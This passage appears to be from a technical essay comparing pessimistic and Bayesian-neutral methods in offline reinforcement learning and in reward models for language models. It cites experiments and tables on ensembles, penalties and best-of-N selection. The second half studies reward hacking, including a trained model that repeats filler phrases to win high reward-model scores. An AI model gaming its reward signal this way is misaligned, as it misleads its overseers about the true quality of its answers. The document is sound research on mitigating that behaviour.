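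NEUBAY's results depend heavily on the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, 5 of 7 with better behaviour and moderately varied actions, and only 3 of 15 with better behaviour but little variety. The maze records are an extreme case. A route planner produced them, so they mostly follow narrow corridors, and the robot earns a reward only when it reaches the goal.

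The methods in these comparisons differ in many design choices besides the penalty, so Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY itself, proportional to how much the networks disagree. The weights in the table below are multiples of the average disagreement on recorded data, not of the posterior standard deviation. The Adroit and AntMaze columns leave out five tasks that the table's makers classed as zero-score.

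| Penalty weight | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

No single penalty weight clearly improved the average score on any benchmark, and heavy penalties usually lowered it. The test somewhat favours the neutral agent, because the penalized versions used settings tuned for a penalty weight of zero. Some individual datasets also improved much more than the averages suggest. On medium-quality records of a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Two other datasets improved by 15 points or more, but each of the three needed a different weight.

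Test-time adaptation can't explain all of NEUBAY's performance. Ni and colleagues also trained a version without memory, which couldn't use earlier events in an episode to work out what kind of environment it was in. It scored 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and 66.8 on NeoRL, compared with 80.1 and 64.7 for the full agent, so a neutral agent can do well on these tasks without adapting. In the mazes, however, the version without memory scored 1.3, compared with 43.2 for the full agent.

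### Is stopping a rollout caution under another name?

NEUBAY stops a rollout when its networks disagree too much, so it does use uncertainty as a warning sign. With an exact posterior, stopping would be unnecessary, because each imagined episode would be a fair sample of what might happen. The stopping rule therefore compensates for imperfect models.

But stopping a rollout doesn't lower the value of an uncertain action, because the agent still adds its estimate of later rewards, which may be high. MOReL, an earlier method, also ends a rollout at high disagreement but adds a large negative reward, which is deliberate pessimism. When Ni and colleagues make NEUBAY stop sooner, at the level of disagreement that only 10% of recorded actions exceed, its D4RL locomotion score falls from 80.1 to 22.5 and its estimates become far too high. A stricter penalty would have lowered the estimates.

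NEUBAY has no explicit penalty, but it isn't a pure test of the neutral rule, because other parts of it are closer to caution. When it updates its estimate of later rewards, it picks two of ten estimates at random and uses the lower one. Ni and colleagues regard this as a standard way to stabilize training, though they acknowledge it may cause mild underestimation. They tried a simpler standard method instead and concluded that the original choice played a secondary role, but the simpler method normally takes the lower of two estimates too. They also tune how much weight the agent gives to real records compared with imagined ones, and describe a high weight on real records as a softer way to limit trust in the model.

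Long rollouts don't require neutrality. Ni and colleagues point to another 2026 method, ADM-v2, which simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and applies a penalty. It benefits most from long rollouts when the penalty is strong.

### Pessimism inside the posterior

Unlike the weights in a real posterior, the pessimistic weights that Lin and colleagues put on their models depend on the scale of the rewards and the number of models drawn. Their method, PhyB, draws ten models and keeps the five that predict the lowest values. If the designer draws more models from the same distribution but still keeps five, the agent becomes more pessimistic on average, because the lowest five of a larger group tend to be lower. Drawing more models from a real posterior would only make the estimate of its average more precise.

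PhyB nevertheless works well, averaging 91.0 on 18 D4RL datasets, ahead of 88.2 for the next best method in its comparison. On the 12 of those datasets that NEUBAY was also tested on, PhyB averages 81.7 and NEUBAY 80.1. PhyB's lead depends on a single dataset, the medium-quality hopping records. Without it, NEUBAY leads by 82.5 to 79.2. The comparison isn't quite even, because Ni and colleagues tuned two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset, while PhyB used the same settings throughout.

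Lin and colleagues' own tests suggest that strong pessimism contributes little to PhyB's success. On three datasets that mix mediocre and expert behaviour, keeping eight of ten models gave higher scores than keeping five, and drawing only five models and keeping them all gave higher scores still. Spreading the weights more evenly over the five models improved the score on 9 of 12 datasets, usually by less than 3%. There is only thin evidence for Lin and colleagues' conclusion that low-quality data call for more pessimism. On the three datasets of random behaviour, more pessimism raised one score by 3%, lowered another by 5% and hardly affected the third.

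Averaging over models mattered more. Replacing the weighted average with a single model from the pessimistic five lowered the score on medium-quality walking records from 95.5 to 81.3, and scores on the other datasets tested also fell. An average is harder to exploit than a single model. Uehara and Sun drew a new model at each step for the same reason.

### When the posterior is only approximate

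NEUBAY performed better when a larger ensemble gave it a better posterior. Its D4RL locomotion score rose from 65.9 with 5 networks to 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100. With 100 networks, the best penalty weight added only 0.3. This fits the Bayesian view that a penalty helps less when the posterior is better, although Ni and colleagues didn't test whether a penalty would have helped the smaller ensembles more.

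The hopping robot is evidence for pessimism. An ensemble of a hundred networks was not enough, and a penalty nearly doubled the score. A Bayesian can reasonably say that the penalty made up for a bad posterior. But the designers had already used the largest ensemble they considered practical, so telling them to improve the posterior wouldn't have solved their problem.

In the mazes, the posterior also seems to have been poor, yet every penalty made NEUBAY worse. A penalty based on disagreement can help only if the networks disagree most where their errors are largest. Networks trained on the same narrow records may make the same error, so that their predictions agree, or their predictions may differ along the route the agent needs to take. Other forms of pessimism can still work. LEQ, the best maze method in Ni and colleagues' comparison, trains its value estimates towards the low end of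 the plausible range.

A designer with only a fixed dataset would have to decide in advance whether her posterior needs a penalty. In these experiments, researchers found the best settings by running policies in the true environment, which is common practice in the field. Buckman and colleagues object that offline learning does not allow this. Ni and colleagues suggest choosing the settings by simulation under the learned posterior instead. That would avoid the test runs, but an error shared by all the networks would distort the simulations too.

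## Does pessimism reduce reward hacking in language models, and why?

Reward models, which score a language model's answers by predicting human preferences, also learn from a fixed set of records. In each record, a person has chosen between two answers. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two answers.

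The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, explains that a larger N makes it more likely that one of the answers is good, but also makes it easier to find an answer that exploits the reward model's errors. Reward hacking occurs when such errors push the score up while true value stays flat or falls.

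Training a language model to maximise a reward model's score can produce extreme reward hacking. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, asked a heavily trained model for an example of a company that gives back to its community. The answer repeated phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure integrity" for several lines. The reward model scored it 7.1, while a larger model used as a proxy for human judgement scored it −0.9.

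Developers have tried many penalties against reward hacking, and some work well. A penalty might work because it adds information that the score lacked, or because it corrects badly estimated scores. Both explanations are compatible with a neutral Bayesian's position, since she would make the same improvements to her posterior. A penalty would count against her position only if it still helped after she had made them.

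### What a correct posterior would do as N grows

Suppose the scores were correct posterior means. The winner's expected true value would equal its score, and the highest of N scores rises on average as N grows. True value would therefore rise too, or level off, but it would never fall. Stretching or squeezing the scale of the scores wouldn't matter, because the ranking would stay the same. So if true value falls as N grows, averaged over many prompts, the reward model is probably ranking answers in the wrong order. (An unlucky set of training data could also cause a fall, since a correct posterior is right only on average over such sets.)

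Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse the fall as a winner's curse and give conditions under which true value changes direction at most once as the search gets harder. Write u for an answer's percentile in the reward model's ranking, as a number from 0 to 1, and g(u) for the average true value of answers at that percentile. The best of N answers then has an expected true value of

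∫₀¹ g(u) N u^(N−1) du

For example, let g(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. True value rises with the score up to about the 95th percentile, then drops to zero at the top. The average true value is 0.49 for a random answer, 0.82 for the highest-scoring of 10, 0.49 again for the highest-scoring of 100, and 0.09 for the highest-scoring of 1,000.

Khalaf and colleagues recommend hedging, which means relying less on the highest score. Their algorithm either finds the best N or keeps N fixed and finds how much randomness to add to the choice. In the example, the best N is 10. But the algorithm needs a sample of answers whose true values are known, and a Bayesian could use that sample to estimate g. If she drew 1,000 answers and kept the one with the highest g(u), its true value would average 0.945. Her sample would have to include enough high-scoring answers to show where g starts to fall.

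Hedging has also had limited success with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests choosing randomly among 75 candidates, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. The paper describes the benefit as modest, and no single amount of randomness was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

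### Averaging several reward models, with and without a penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled comparison in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true values and used that model to label pairs of answers. They then trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on those labels, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. To combine the five scores, they took the average, the minimum, or the average minus half the variance.

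With correct labels, true value didn't fall as N rose to 12,500 under any of the three rules, and each rule did up to about 30% better than a single reward model. The researchers then flipped a quarter of the labels, to roughly match how often human raters disagree. True value now fell at high N under the plain average, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. All three rules still beat single models, by up to about 75%.

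Much of the improvement over single models therefore came from averaging, which a neutral Bayesian would do anyway. The fall under noisy labels suggests that the average was a poor posterior mean in that case. One likely reason is that the usual formula for people's choices doesn't allow for random flips. If answer 1 scores 5 points higher than answer 2, the formula gives only a 0.7% chance that the label favours answer 2, so training has to distort the scores to fit a flipped label. A Bayesian who knew about the flips would put that chance at about 25%, and the label would have much less influence. Coste and colleagues didn't train a reward model that allowed for flips, so their penalties may have made up for a faulty model of label errors.

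They also trained the language model against the combined scores. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced reward hacking, and adding a small KL penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it. With a single reward model, preventing reward hacking took a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to pessimism. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human judgements instead of labels from a larger model. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, five from each of five pretrained models. In best-of-N selection, averaging the scores of five models usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and taking the minimum did worse overall. Cautious rules did slightly better only for smaller reward models on one summarization task.

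Which reward models were combined mattered more than how they were combined. On the same summarization task, summaries chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3% when they shared their pretraining and to 90% when they were pretrained separately.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared six ways of using five reward models on 120 maths problems with 32 candidate answers each. Using the minimum score and using an uncertainty penalty each picked a correct answer for 13 problems, compared with 12 for the plain average. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so this test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

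Penalties based on disagreement are also noisy themselves. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five models is typically off by about 71%. A search through thousands of answers will therefore tend to favour those whose five scores agree by chance.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tested a variance penalty in training and measured how often a larger judge model preferred the trained model's output to a reference answer.

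| Task and model | No ensemble penalty | Variance penalty | Ono and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

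The variance penalty made every summarizer worse and both instruction-following models better. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the penalized versions used three smaller reward models instead of one larger one. Ono and colleagues also tuned every method with the same judge that graded the results.

Their own method is usually better than either alternative, and it resembles shrinkage more than pessimism. It moves each answer's score towards the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt, so low scores rise as well as high ones falling. The size of the adjustment is proportional to how far the answer's features lie from the group's average features. If the adjustment is 0.6, an answer 1 point above the average ends up 0.4 above it, and an answer 1 point below ends up 0.4 below. Unlike shrinkage, the same adjustment can also carry a score past the average,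 so an answer 0.5 points above it would end up 0.1 below.

### Errors that all the reward models share

Combining several reward models can't remove a mistake they all make. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against an average of five reward models, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human preference data. When they trained for summary quality, summaries doubled in length. When they trained for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out more of the numbers. All five reward models scored these changes as improvements, even though each had been pretrained separately.

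Reward models that make the same error disagree little, so a penalty on disagreement is small. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Training can push a language model into that region, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that no rule based only on reward models' scores can distinguish an error shared by all the models from a difference in an answer's true value. Each score is the true value plus an error, so raising the true value and lowering every model's error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. For example, if five models all give an answer a score of 2, the answer could be worth 2, with no errors, or 0, with a shared error of 2.

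Disagreement can even be a misleading guide to the reliability of an average. Suppose the errors of J models each have variance 1, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The average score then has an error variance of

1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J

and the expected variance among the J scores is

(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

These add up to 1, so one rises as the other falls. With five models, the figures are:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Variance among the scores |
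|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

A penalty on disagreement among reward models would therefore be smallest when their average is least reliable. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, averaging four real reward models reduced the error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would.

A Bayesian who has only the scores can't detect a shared error either. She needs an assumption about how large shared errors are, or an outside check on some of the answers. A stronger reward model is a doubtful check, because its own errors would look exactly like errors shared by all the others. Checking answers directly avoids this problem but can take a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to put a guaranteed limit on an ensemble's error using 80 pairs of answers to maths problems. The limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise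 one would require about 100,000 pairs.

### Is an unfamiliar answer a worse answer?

A penalty can avoid this limit if it uses information besides the scores. Yu and colleagues use a second network's prediction error, which is larger for unfamiliar answers. They train this network to predict the numbers that a reward model computes internally while it reads an answer. The training answers are the language model's own answers to problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions, and don't need to be marked right or wrong.

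The researchers put the reward and the penalty on a common scale, then selected among N answers from a small language model, with N up to 512, using the reward alone, the penalty alone, or both. True value was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They also tested MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives each rule's highest accuracy at any N, followed by its accuracy at N = 512.

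| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty prevented most of the fall in accuracy. The exact weight wasn't critical. In a separate test, where the weight ranged from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (penalty alone), accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% at 0, 80.2% at 0.6, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% at 1.

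On the two harder sets, the penalty worked better without the reward, which is hard to explain as caution. When N = 1 there is only one answer to choose from, so all three rules have the same accuracy. On BIG-Bench Hard that accuracy can't have been much above 17.3%, the highest that the reward alone reached at any N. Choosing the most familiar of 512 answers gave 22.1%, so familiar answers were better than average. Distrust of the reward model gives no reason to expect that. Shrinkage can't explain the result either, because this rule doesn't use the reward.

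Familiarity must therefore help predict whether an answer is correct. Yu and colleagues attribute the result to the reward model giving high scores on hard problems to answers that only look good. That explains the fall to 1.7%, but not the rise to 22.1%. Format may be part of the reason. In one of their examples, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format from first out of 1,000 by reward to 996th. On another problem, it moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

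A penalty for strangeness can reflect information about what strange answers are worth on average, or only caution about how much they vary. Suppose a familiar answer and a strange one both score 2, but familiar answers with that score have been worth 1.5 on average and strange ones 0.5. A penalty of 1 for strangeness ranks the two correctly, and so does a posterior that takes strangeness into account, without any penalty. If both kinds have instead been worth 1.0 on average, but strange answers have varied more, the penalty still favours the familiar answer but no longer raises the average worth of the answers chosen.

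A Bayesian could use the reward U and the unfamiliarity F together, and estimate an answer's true value as

a + bU − cF

She would fit a, b and c to a sample of marked answers. If the three quantities are jointly normal, the resulting estimate is the exact posterior mean. The coefficient c acts as the penalty weight, but it reflects how much worse unfamiliar answers have been. On BIG-Bench Hard, she would probably have found that b was close to zero or negative among the highest-scoring answers, since accuracy fell so far as N rose. She would then have ignored the reward or counted it against an answer. The combined rule kept rewarding high scores, and its accuracy ended at 11.0%.

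Defenders of pessimism can reply that Yu and colleagues built their penalty without marked answers, whereas fitting b and c to each new kind of task would require some. This is a practical advantage, but combining the penalty with the reward worked best on GSM8K, while using the penalty alone worked best on the other sets, so a designer without marked answers would have had to guess which to use.

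The familiarity signal's usefulness also depends on what the reward model has learned about answers. When the second network predicted a random network's output instead of the reward model's internal numbers, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors made smaller errors but led to lower accuracy (78.4% and 80.2%, compared with at least 81.3% for the simpler ones). Yu and colleagues think the larger networks became too good at predicting unusual answers.

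### Do Bayesian reward models still benefit from a penalty?

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to improve the posterior itself. Their reward model computes an answer's score as

θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

where each θ measures how strongly a feature appears in the answer and each Φ is that feature's weight for all answers. None of these numbers can be negative, and the prior favours values near zero, so a feature has to be useful across many comparisons to keep a substantial weight. Duan and colleagues expect this to suppress features such as length, which often accompany good answers without making them good.

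They tested this on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for theirs. When both models learned from 40,000 comparisons, theirs predicted human preferences with 74.2% accuracy, against 68.8% for the ordinary model. In best-of-N selection, the ordinary model showed reward hacking as the number of candidates grew, while their model's scores stayed in line with those of a stronger judge.

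These results support the Bayesian claim that a better prior can reduce reward hacking without a penalty. The new model also performed better with wrong labels, which had caused the plain average to fail in Coste and colleagues' experiment. But Duan and colleagues didn't test their model with a penalty in their main experiments, so a penalty might have improved it further.

Yang and colleagues come closest to testing this directly. They take an ordinary trained reward model and approximate the posterior for the weights adjusted in training with a normal distribution centred on the trained values. Each answer then has a normal distribution of possible rewards. Its mean is the ordinary model's score, and its standard deviation should be larger for answers unlike the training data. A neutral agent with this posterior would therefore rank answers exactly as the ordinary model does.

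The researchers compared this neutral ranking with penalized ones in best-of-N selection, with up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Under the neutral ranking, true value (again measured by a larger reward model) eventually fell. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance gave considerably better results. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance penalty may have worked slightly better. A penalty also gave better results than a plain average of several reward models.

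This is the best evidence here that a penalty can help an agent that already has a posterior. But the fall in true value suggests that the posterior means were already wrong. The method adds a measure of uncertainty to each score without changing the score, so if ordinary training had left the scores of unfamiliar answers too high, they stayed too high. In that case, the penalty may have supplied the missing shrinkage.

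### The missing comparison

A fairer test would compare selection by well-calibrated posterior means with selection by the same means minus a penalty. None of these studies does this. Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues, and Afrin and Shihab compare penalties with plain averages of scores, and Yu and colleagues compare their penalty with a raw score. Yang and colleagues use a single posterior for both rankings, but don't first show that its means are accurate for the answers a long search selects.

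For this test, the agent's mean estimates must be accurate at each level of uncertainty, which ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee. Among answers with an estimate of 1.0, the very uncertain ones and the nearly certain ones must both be worth 1.0 on average. In the example with two answers that score 2, an agent that looks only at scores would estimate both at 1.0 if familiar and strange answers were equally common. Its estimates would be calibrated, because answers it values at 1.0 are worth 1.0 on average, but a penalty on strangeness would still improve its choices.

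A researcher could arrange this by grading a large sample of answers, grouping them by estimate and by uncertainty, and correcting the estimate in each group. She would then try several penalty weights on new prompts. If the corrected estimates remained accurate, the best weight would be zero, since the agent would already have used all its information. If a positive weight still did better, she could check the selected answers to see where her corrections had failed.

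Her marked sample would have to include answers like those that get selected. With N = 512, the winner's average percentile is 99.8. A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain only about two ranked that high, so she would also need to mark the winners of many searches.
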